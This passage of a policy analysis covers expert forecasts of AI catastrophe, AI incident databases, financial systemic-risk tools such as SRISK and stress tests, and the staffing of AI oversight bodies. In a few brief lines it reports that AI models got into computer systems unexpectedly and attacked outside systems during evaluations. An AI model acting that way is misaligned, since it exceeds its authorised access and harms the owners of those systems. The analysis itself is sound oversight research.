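| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
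| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | shown only in a chart | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | over 10% | shown only in a chart | 11% |

The intervals indicate how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, but they don't measure how wrong such experts might be as a group. The interval for power centralisation includes the averages for both weapons and false information, so the order of the risks means little. The five risks with the highest average severity all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

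The panel expected modest safeguards to help much more against an AI race than against environmental harm. In their comments, experts said some risks persist because of economic and political structures that developers can't fix by making a model safer. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the safeguards in only one sentence, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

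The figure for environmental harm is hard to interpret because counting deaths and counting money give very different answers. Estimates of the deaths from the Southaven turbines run from about 4 to 34 a year, and even at the top of that range it would take nearly 6,000 such sites to kill a million people in five years. Data centres emit roughly 175 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from each tonne at about $190 in 2023. If AI is responsible for 40% of those emissions, the damage over five years would be about $67 billion before any growth, which is not far from "catastrophic". An average of 17% could easily combine near-zero estimates from experts who counted deaths with high estimates from experts who counted money.

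### Can all 24 risks be above 5%?

Even with pragmatic mitigations, the panel gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns readers not to combine these into one overall figure, because the categories overlap. But we can work out what the figures imply about the overlap:

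P = S / h

Here P is the chance of at least one catastrophe, S is the sum of the probabilities for the 24 categories, and h is the average number of categories affected if at least one catastrophe happens. The five highest probabilities add up to 58%, and the other 19 to at least 95%, so S is at least 1.53. If a developer in a hurry released a model that helped someone start a pandemic, that might count under five categories: dangerous capabilities, weapons, competitive dynamics, governance failure and security vulnerabilities. If five categories were typical, P would be about 31%. For P to be as low as 12%, the highest single estimate, a typical catastrophe would have to involve about 13 categories.

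A 31% chance within five years is plausible if a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, but much harder to believe if it takes a million deaths. Some of the individual estimates also look too high. One of the 24 risks is unequal performance across groups, such as speech recognition that works poorly for certain accents, and it is hard to see how that could do catastrophic harm by 2030. People who have to spread points over five boxes tend to leave a few in each. A few high estimates can also raise an average. If nine experts give a catastrophe no chance and the tenth gives it 50%, the average is 5%.

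The way the team recruited the panel probably pushed the numbers up further. Of 826 people invited directly or through a colleague, 163 took part. The rest of the panel came through a public form and professional networks, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risks are presumably more worried than those who ignore it. Panel members rated the risks they specialise in. About 79% of them came from Europe or North America, where people may picture unemployment or a failing democracy quite differently from people in Kenya or India.

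Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They describe the averages as expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies (estimates are calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time). They cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. They also find their results consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that margin would allow a true figure of 2% where the panel said 20%.

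The same caution applies to the study's best-known result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. But they also argue that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% risk as intolerable, and in the press release Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, compares that risk with those in nuclear power and aviation. Probabilities in those industries rest largely on failure records, while the study's are averages of expert opinion. The count of 18 therefore deserves little weight. A more reliable result is that specialists rated power centralisation and false information about as severe as weapons and cyberattacks.

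### Making forecasts that someone can check

The study took three months and covered risks for which no trial or registry exists. A regulator that rejected expert judgement would still rely on someone's judgement, probably that of a few officials who never wrote down their reasons. AI has advanced a great deal since November 2025, and organisers could repeat the panel with the same people to see how far that has changed their minds.

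Expert panels are most useful when someone later compares their forecasts with events. A common measure is the Brier score:

B = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A panel that gave 13% to an event that never happened scores 0.017, and one that gave it 3% scores 0.001. If the event did happen, they would score 0.757 and 0.941. One event is a poor test, because something with a 13% chance fails to happen 87% of the time, so a fair comparison needs dozens of forecasts.

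Some of the panel's answers could be scored in September 2030, especially at the middle levels of the scale. Investigators could count the deaths and direct losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks if someone defines "AI-enabled" in advance. The privacy column has thresholds of 1,000 and 1 million people, which makes data leaks fairly easy to score. A global collapse of democracy would be obvious, but people would argue about AI's part in it, as they have argued about TikTok's in Romania. Someone would also have to decide whether governments carried on as usual or adopted pragmatic mitigations, and the forecasts for the scenario that didn't happen can never be tested.

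The organisers could fix much of this by adding short-term questions about figures that agencies already publish, such as data centres' electricity use in 2028 or the employment rate of young graduates in exposed occupations. Experts who predicted these figures well would deserve more trust on questions that nobody can score.

The scale also needs work, because none of its ten types of harm covers a gradual loss of judgement. Experts who worried about this had no obvious category for it. Overreliance on AI, which is close to what Anthropic studied in its logs, ranked 20th for severity but eighth when experts named their three greatest concerns.

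### How an event becomes an incident

Incident databases record what has already happened. The best known is the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a news story or other public document. Following the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor checks that there was a specific event, that an AI system was involved, that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it, that someone was harmed or narrowly escaped harm, and that at least one source supports the account. An allegation is enough, and several reports about one event count as one incident.

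Trends and general criticism don't qualify as incidents. If a study finds a pattern but doesn't identify individual cases, editors file it as an "issue". The estimated 25% fall in activity on Stack Overflow can't be an incident because it has no particular victim or date. The latest version of the guide, from October 2026, lets editors tag "information integrity" or "environmental quality" as the thing harmed, but there still has to be an event.

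The causal test excludes more. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposes staff data because of ordinary access controls. This doesn't count, because AI was the programme's purpose, not the cause of the leak. By the same reasoning, air pollution from turbines used to train a chatbot would probably not count.

These rules are sensible for a collection of cases from which engineers and regulators can learn how systems fail, but they make the number of incidents a bad measure of total harm. For example, two events added in mid-2026 each count as one incident. In one, scammers reportedly used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for money. In the other, Discord's moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 people by mistake.

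The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, collects far more cases by running software over the news. In early December 2026 its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm, and the software applies the term broadly. Recent hazards include Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction and a talk on deepfakes that the Greek prime minister gave to students, so the total can rise because politicians are talking about AI. A diffuse harm can also enter the count through a lawsuit. The software logged an incident when parents in eight American states sued Google, alleging that its Gemini tools erode pupils' critical thinking, though pupils whose parents did not sue may have been harmed just as much.

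### What a rising count means

The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Globaia, which cites Stanford University's AI Index. AI use has grown enormously over the same period, so harm per user could still have fallen. Reporters have also become more interested in the subject. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database keeps revising its figures for past years. The OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

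Incident counts can depend as much on editors' choices as on events. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 by theme, and 25 of them are political influence operations. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed fake videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Similar searches in other small countries would probably find many cases too.

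Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases their records miss by comparing two lists. If one list contains n₁ cases, another contains n₂, and m cases appear on both, the true total is roughly n₁ × n₂ / m. With 200 AI scams on one list, 300 on another and 60 on both, the estimate is 1,000, although the lists contain only 440 different scams. The method assumes that the lists are independent. Incident databases all depend on the press, so they overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate comes out too low. It would be more accurate if one list came from banks or the police. The method can't measure harms that don't occur as distinct cases.

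Severity is hard to judge even after an incident has happened. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's cases and rate their harm on a five-level scale much like the panel's. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two human reviewers rated ten incidents for ten types of harm each. Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models matched or beat that figure, but it is a low standard. If two people who have read the same reports disagree this much about what happened, forecasts on a similar scale must contain a lot of noise.

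### Where the two rankings differ

| Risk | Panel's chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Closest group among the 148 new incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 11, on AI agents and cybersecurity |
| Power centralisation | 18% | None |
| Environmental harm | 17% | None |
| False information | 13% | 19, on errors in court filings, journalism and other records |
| Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 5, together with pricing and profiling |
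| Fraud and scams | Not among the five most severe risks | 27 |

The panel's estimates and the incident counts are largely compatible, because the panel estimated how bad things could get by 2030, while the database contains what has already happened. Fraud, for example, can be the most common harm and still be unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

For power centralisation and environmental harm, the gap mostly reflects how the database works. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates only one incident above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. Two of the new incidents concern data centres, but both are about propaganda against them. An official who allocated money by incident counts would spend nothing on pollution that satellites can measure. The panel's ratings would make it a leading threat, but they come from at most 34 people, who may have been answering different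 questions. Emissions monitors and electricity meters are better evidence of environmental harm than either the incident counts or the panel.

If a panel forecast next year's incidents by type, the organisers could score its forecasts within twelve months instead of five years. But an editor who spent the spring researching one country could change which experts turned out to be right, by finding more incidents there. The organisers would need a fixed search, with the same sources and hours of work each year, before they could score forecasts against the count.

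## What financial regulators built after 2008, and what AI oversight bodies have

Measuring the same thing the same way every year requires permanent staff and reliable access to data. Before 2008, financial regulators had both for individual banks, but few were responsible for monitoring the whole system. Each bank could look sound on its own even though many held the same mortgage investments and had lent to one another. When American house prices fell, these banks ran into trouble at the same time.

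### What governments created

The G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to coordinate national authorities and watch for risks that cross borders. In 2010 the US Congress created a council of regulators and an Office of Financial Research, and the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board. Hacker and colleagues quote the EU board's legal definition of systemic risk, "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. The definition is broad, but it specifies the system at risk and the damage to look for. Britain gave the task of monitoring systemic risk to the Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England, which can direct the regulators of banks and markets to use certain tools.

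These bodies also needed data that nobody had collected. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, no regulator could see who owed what to whom in the market for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Firms now have to report these trades to central registers, and large American hedge funds report confidentially on their borrowing. Each firm that trades has a 20-character code, so officials can link its records across countries. An auditor looking for job applicants whom every employer's software rejects similarly needs to link each applicant's records across employers.

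In a stress test, a regulator describes a hypothetical crisis, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and estimates how much each bank would lose. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banks and found that ten needed a combined total of about $75 billion more in capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses. Those ten banks had to raise the money. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a company writes its own scenario, assesses itself against it and decides what counts as a bad result.

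### A bank's shortfall in one number

One of the best-known measures of systemic risk is SRISK, which the economists Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle developed. It estimates how much capital a bank would lack in a crisis, using only its accounts and share price:

SRISK = kD − (1 − k)W(1 − L)

Here D is the bank's debt, W is the market value of its shares, L is the fraction of W that the shares would be expected to lose in a crisis, and k is the share of its assets the bank must hold as capital.

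The shortfall is the capital a bank needs after the crisis minus the capital it has left. The capital it has left is the value of its shares, W(1 − L). Its assets are worth that amount plus its debt, D, so the capital it needs is k(D + W(1 − L)).

Take a bank with debts of $900 billion and shares worth $100 billion, which would lose 40% of their value in a crisis. If k is 8%, the shortfall is 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 100 × 0.6, or 72 − 55.2, which is $16.8 billion. Small changes in the inputs matter a great deal:

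| Case (debt of $900 billion, k = 8%) | Share value | Expected loss | Result, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | $100 billion | 40% | $16.8 short |
| A milder crisis | $100 billion | 20% | $1.6 to spare |
| A worse crisis | $100 billion | 60% | $35.2 short |
| A boom doubles the share price | $200 billion | 40% | $38.4 to spare |

The measure's main weakness is that it understates risk in a boom, as the last row shows. The bank has the same debts and may have made the same bad loans, but it looks far safer because investors are optimistic. Bankers tend to take their worst risks during booms. The estimate of L is also based on how the shares behaved in the past, so it is a poor guide to new kinds of crisis. SRISK is still useful for ranking banks. When Brownlees and Engle calculated it for the years before 2008, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns ranked near the top well before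 they collapsed.

Stress tests have failed too, usually because the regulator tested for the wrong crisis. Ireland's two largest banks passed the European test of July 2010, and four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's main scenarios had assumed that rates would fall in a crisis, and the bank was not due to be tested until 2024.

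Even so, a shortfall in dollars has a great advantage over the election measures in earlier sections, because regulators can add up the shortfalls of all banks, compare the total with the size of the economy, and order each bank to raise a specific sum. The election measures have no common unit. To add a two-degree drop in warmth towards the other party to a shift of 0.15 percentage points in votes and 13 million inaccurate claims, someone would have to decide how many false claims are as bad as one changed vote. The panel of 272 experts used a scale that equates different harms in this way, on which systematic voter suppression ranks level with a loss of $1 million.

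Democratic harm also has no equivalent of k, the 8% threshold. That figure is partly a political choice, since a higher one makes banks safer but loans more expensive, but once regulators set it, anyone can check whether a bank meets it. Nobody has agreed how much hostility or falsehood an electorate can withstand, and a weighted index would hide that disagreement in its weights. The European Systemic Risk Board's quarterly dashboard of separate indicators is probably a better model for elections, because readers can see when one measure improves while another gets worse.

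### How they track AI

Financial authorities now treat AI as a possible source of systemic risk, but even with these advantages they have found it hard to measure. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) and received 28 replies from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. Most of the reporting was voluntary, so the data probably leave out some of the firms with the most to hide.

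The Financial Stability Board suggests tracking adoption through inventories of what firms use AI for, split by activity, type of AI and importance. To measure dependence on suppliers, it suggests counting the critical services that rely on a single provider and the large institutions whose critical operations run on outside AI. It also wants authorities to check how easily a firm could switch providers. All of these can be counted, but the results depend on what is included. If ten banks each buy a chatbot from a different developer, and all ten developers rent computers from one cloud company, a register of direct suppliers will show no concentration. Firms also differ in whether they classify a purchased model that they have modified as "third-party" or as their own.

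The hardest thing to track is herding, where many AI systems react to the same news in the same way and all sell at once. The organisation found that no direct indicator of this exists, so authorities have to use proxies such as the number of institutions that rely on the same model. A working paper it cites, by Qiang Cheng and colleagues, used ChatGPT outages instead. It found that outages were associated with changes in stock trading volume, in how much prices moved and in the gap between buying and selling prices. An outage removes the tool from everyone at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the market, so researchers can compare trading with and without it. No regulator could order such a test, though it covers only the first hours without the tool. Researchers could use the same outages to study other effects of chatbots, such as how they change the number of questions people post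 on public forums.

Britain has some of the best public data on AI use in finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, have surveyed the industry every two years. According to the Financial Stability Board, outside suppliers provided 17% of AI uses in 2022 and 33% in 2024. Over the same period, the three most common model providers went from accounting for 18% of all the providers firms named to 44%.

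The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out this autumn. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that matter most to firms. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 33%, which covers all uses. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives more of the results. Four in five firms use AI agents, but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expect agents to carry out trades within a year. Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24% of firms say they understand their outside systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's own assurances about security.

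About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they reported on themselves, so differences of a few points mean little. But the gap between 24% and 81% is large enough to suggest that a regulator who asks banks about their AI will often get the supplier's answer second-hand.

### The British argument over stress tests

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the authorities to give up their "wait and see" approach and run stress tests designed for AI, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, had told the lawmakers that a market stress test for AI would be valuable, Claims Journal (2026) reports. Since 2024 the Treasury has also been able to designate an important cloud or AI supplier as a "critical third party", which puts it under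 the financial regulators' oversight. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not designated any, which the Treasury Committee criticised.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the criticism in April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), she said the Bank was already analysing AI scenarios, building them into cyber tests and working with foreign counterparts to simulate when trading agents start to herd. She wrote that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, though this could change quickly. Treasury officials were still gathering evidence on suppliers.

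The concern grew over the summer, mainly because of AI's hacking abilities. Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank and the FSB, raised the risks from frontier models in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey told firms to prepare for disruption at many of them at once. In the British survey, 88% of firms expected AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

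By November the MPs had got part of what they wanted. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience will include a frontier AI scenario, and that this December financial authorities will rehearse their response to several simultaneous AI incidents. The Bank has also set up a forum where firms with access to advanced models share what they learn with regulators. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that common technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected.

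It is less certain that the Bank of England will test for herding. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise and that officials had not yet decided. The current exercise tests what happens if investors lose faith in AI and the value of AI companies falls, but it does not test what happens if AI systems do the investing. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has since examined how AI agents might react when many of them receive similar information (Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026)).

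An outage is much easier to test than herding, because officials only have to decide which services stop and for how long. To test herding, they need to know how thousands of agents would respond to prices and to one another, and few firms yet let agents trade. The Bank's caution about a market test was therefore reasonable in April, but it will become less so as firms give agents more freedom. The delay over suppliers is much harder to defend, since the regulators already knew that a few companies provide most of the computing.

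### Who watches the AI companies

Oversight of AI outside finance is younger and much thinner. Official figures give a rough idea of its size, although most are from 2025 and some of these bodies have probably grown since:

| Body | Staff | Access to data | What it can make a company do |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, platforms | About 200 planned for the end of 2025 | Can demand it | Change its service or pay a fine |
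| European Commission, AI Office | More than 125 in 2025 | Can demand it | Restrict or withdraw a model, or pay a fine |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements | Nothing |
| Anthropic's societal impacts team | Nine in late 2025, according to The Verge | The company's own logs | Nothing, but it can advise managers |
| FCA, for comparison | About 5,000 | Can demand it | Pay a fine or stop doing business |

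The Commission's platform team has the strongest combination of powers and staff, but its 200 people oversee 25 very large services, or only eight people per service. Those eight have to cover illegal products, children's safety, advertising and elections, and face some of the world's best-paid lawyers. This partly explains why the TikTok election case is still open after two years.

The AI Office employs lawyers, economists and technology specialists, but many of them work on promoting AI research and its use by business. Its safety unit has only about 40 people, and the summer's hacking incidents have taken up much of their time, so they have probably had little or no time for the slower harms listed in the Code of Practice's appendix.

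The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year but no legal powers, so it depends on developers voluntarily letting it test their models. It has nevertheless done some of the best work on AI's effects on society. Its researchers led the persuasion experiment with nearly 77,000 British adults, which few university departments could have afforded. But the government can redirect the institute whenever it likes. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so a researcher could not have relied on it to support a ten-year study of bias in AI models.

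Companies' own teams have the best data but the least independence. Anthropic's nine-person societal impacts team can study conversations that no regulator has ever seen, so it can learn more about some harms than a hundred people without that access. But it can't compel the company to act on its results or publish them, and it can't see competitors' logs.

The audit firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG each employ more than 250,000 people worldwide, mostly accountants, consultants and tax advisers who know how to check whether a company followed its procedures. Few of them have run an experiment on voters or measured an injury rate. The firms could hire people who have, but they have little reason to while regulators accept audit opinions based on documents and interviews.

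### The American commitments

The United States is relying on companies and auditors. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter the following month (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

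Deadlines announced on 3 December give SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic until 31 December 2026 to set up their own safety-monitoring teams and appoint outside auditors, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day.

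Hiring auditors is a start, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that they have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The standards are internal, so they may differ among the six companies, and an auditor can only be as strict as the standard it audits against. The controls address risks such as models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which this summer's incidents showed to be a serious danger. An auditor could check all of these controls without examining how a chatbot affects its users' judgement or an election.

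The government has limited capacity of its own to check the results. An order earlier in the year asked security agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving them access to models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that the order gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department team that has tested models for safety for several years. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* argues that developers have an economic incentive to talk up what their models can do, which is a good reason for the government to be able to evaluate them itself. Thirty days is enough to test for hacking skills, but a test of lasting persuasion could take up the whole period. Researchers in the large British persuasion experiment had to wait about a month after the conversations to see how much of the effect had lasted.

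### Keeping up with a moving risk

An oversight body has to exist before the harm occurs, because nobody can record a baseline afterwards. If Romanian officials had been recording what TikTok showed to ordinary users since the summer of 2024, judges could at least have compared October with November. The need for a baseline is the main argument for keeping permanent staff, even in years when they find nothing.

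How often they need to measure depends on how fast the risk is changing. If something doubles every T months, a figure that is a months old is too low by a factor of

2^(a/T)

Suppose the number of AI agents in British finance doubles every 12 months, and the authorities publish a survey every two years, six months after collecting the answers. Just before the next results come out, the latest figure is 30 months old and too low by a factor of 5.7. If the survey were quarterly and took a month to publish, the latest figure would be at most four months old and too low by a factor of 1.26. Quarterly surveys cost more and annoy respondents, so they need to be short. One authority told the Financial Stability Board that it got a very high response to a voluntary survey because the questions were simple.

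Some changes can't wait for the next survey, so a body also needs triggers that force a new assessment. Banking has a good example in the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times. Officials compare total lending, as a percentage of the economy, with its long-run trend. Under the international guide, the buffer starts when lending is 2 percentage points above trend and reaches its usual maximum of 2.5% at 10 points above:

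buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points suggests a buffer of 1.25%. Officials can depart from the guide, but they have to explain why, which makes it much harder to quietly ignore a boom.

Regulators could require a chatbot company to repeat its assessment when its weekly users grow by half, when it gives the chatbot a memory, or when the share of severe conversations in its logs doubles. Any such numbers would be somewhat arbitrary at first, as the 2 and the 10 were. The Digital Services Act requires a new assessment when a new feature is likely to have a "critical impact", but it sets no numerical threshold. The incident protocol that the European Board for Digital Services is developing could be a good place to add some numbers.

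The mix of skills is harder to get right than the number of people. The cases so far have needed epidemiologists, ergonomists, election lawyers, atmospheric chemists who can read satellite data, and programmers who can rerun a feed without the fake accounts. AI testers also need security skills, since Martin lists the UK institute among the organisations whose evaluations led models to attack outside systems. A team of 40 can't employ all these specialists, but it can employ a few who know whom else to call, and set aside enough money to hire outside help at short notice. The Bank of England already gets help with AI agents from the AI Security Institute in this way.

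How freely these bodies can report bad news depends on their funding. The FCA collects more than £700 million a year in fees from the firms it regulates, and no single firm can withhold its share. The Commission charges large platforms a fee for supervising them, but caps it at 0.05% of a company's worldwide profit. Companies that make a loss therefore pay nothing, and OpenAI could be one of them once ChatGPT comes under the Act's duties. A levy also offers limited protection if politicians control how the body spends it. The US Office of Financial Research is funded by fees from large banks, but it is part of the Treasury, which planned in 2018 to cut the Office's staff by about a third.

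Oversight is weakest when a company chooses and pays its own examiner. Before 2008, credit rating agencies earned their fees from the banks whose mortgage investments they rated, and they gave top ratings to many investments that soon collapsed. AI companies' auditors will be in much the same position. A simple improvement would be to have companies pay into a common fund and a regulator assign the auditors, so that an auditor could not lose a client by writing a critical report.

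### The case for sector regulators

Many regulators think this capacity belongs with them rather than with new AI bodies. The authorities that the Financial Stability Board interviewed preferred to keep rules that apply to any technology and rely on existing frameworks unless AI-specific ones become necessary. In October the board published 12 sound practices for firms that adopt AI (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). The FCA lets firms try out AI under supervision, and its *AI in financial services* (2026) describes good and poor examples from this work.

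There is a strong case for relying on sector regulators, which already have inspectors, legal powers and, most importantly, baseline data. The American workplace safety regulator has decades of injury records, while a new AI agency would have to start from zero. Warehouse inspectors also know how to recognise back injuries and which managers hide them. It hardly matters to workers whether a language model, an older algorithm or a human supervisor sets their pace, so a rule about pace protects them better than a rule about AI. Specialised AI bodies may also focus too much on the newest models and miss harm from ordinary scheduling software.

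The argument is weaker where the cause lies outside the sector. Financial regulators are among the best-funded regulators, yet they told the Financial Stability Board that they struggle to monitor AI suppliers beyond their legal reach. A school inspectorate or a small country's election authority would find it even harder to get data from OpenAI. If 20 regulators each tested the same model, they would also waste money and compete for the same few experts. Some harms also fall outside every sector. No regulator oversees civic discourse, for example, and most people would not want one to.

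The European Systemic Risk Board has a secretariat of only a few dozen people, because national authorities and the European Central Bank collect most of the data and do much of the analysis. An AI body could be similarly small if it tested models, demanded data from developers and passed the test results and data to the regulators who can recognise injuries, bad loans or false polling dates. Those regulators would measure the harm and report back in a common format. This arrangement would fail if they collected no data, and at present many don't collect any. The AI body should therefore be able to require a few figures from each regulator every year and publish the names of those that send none.
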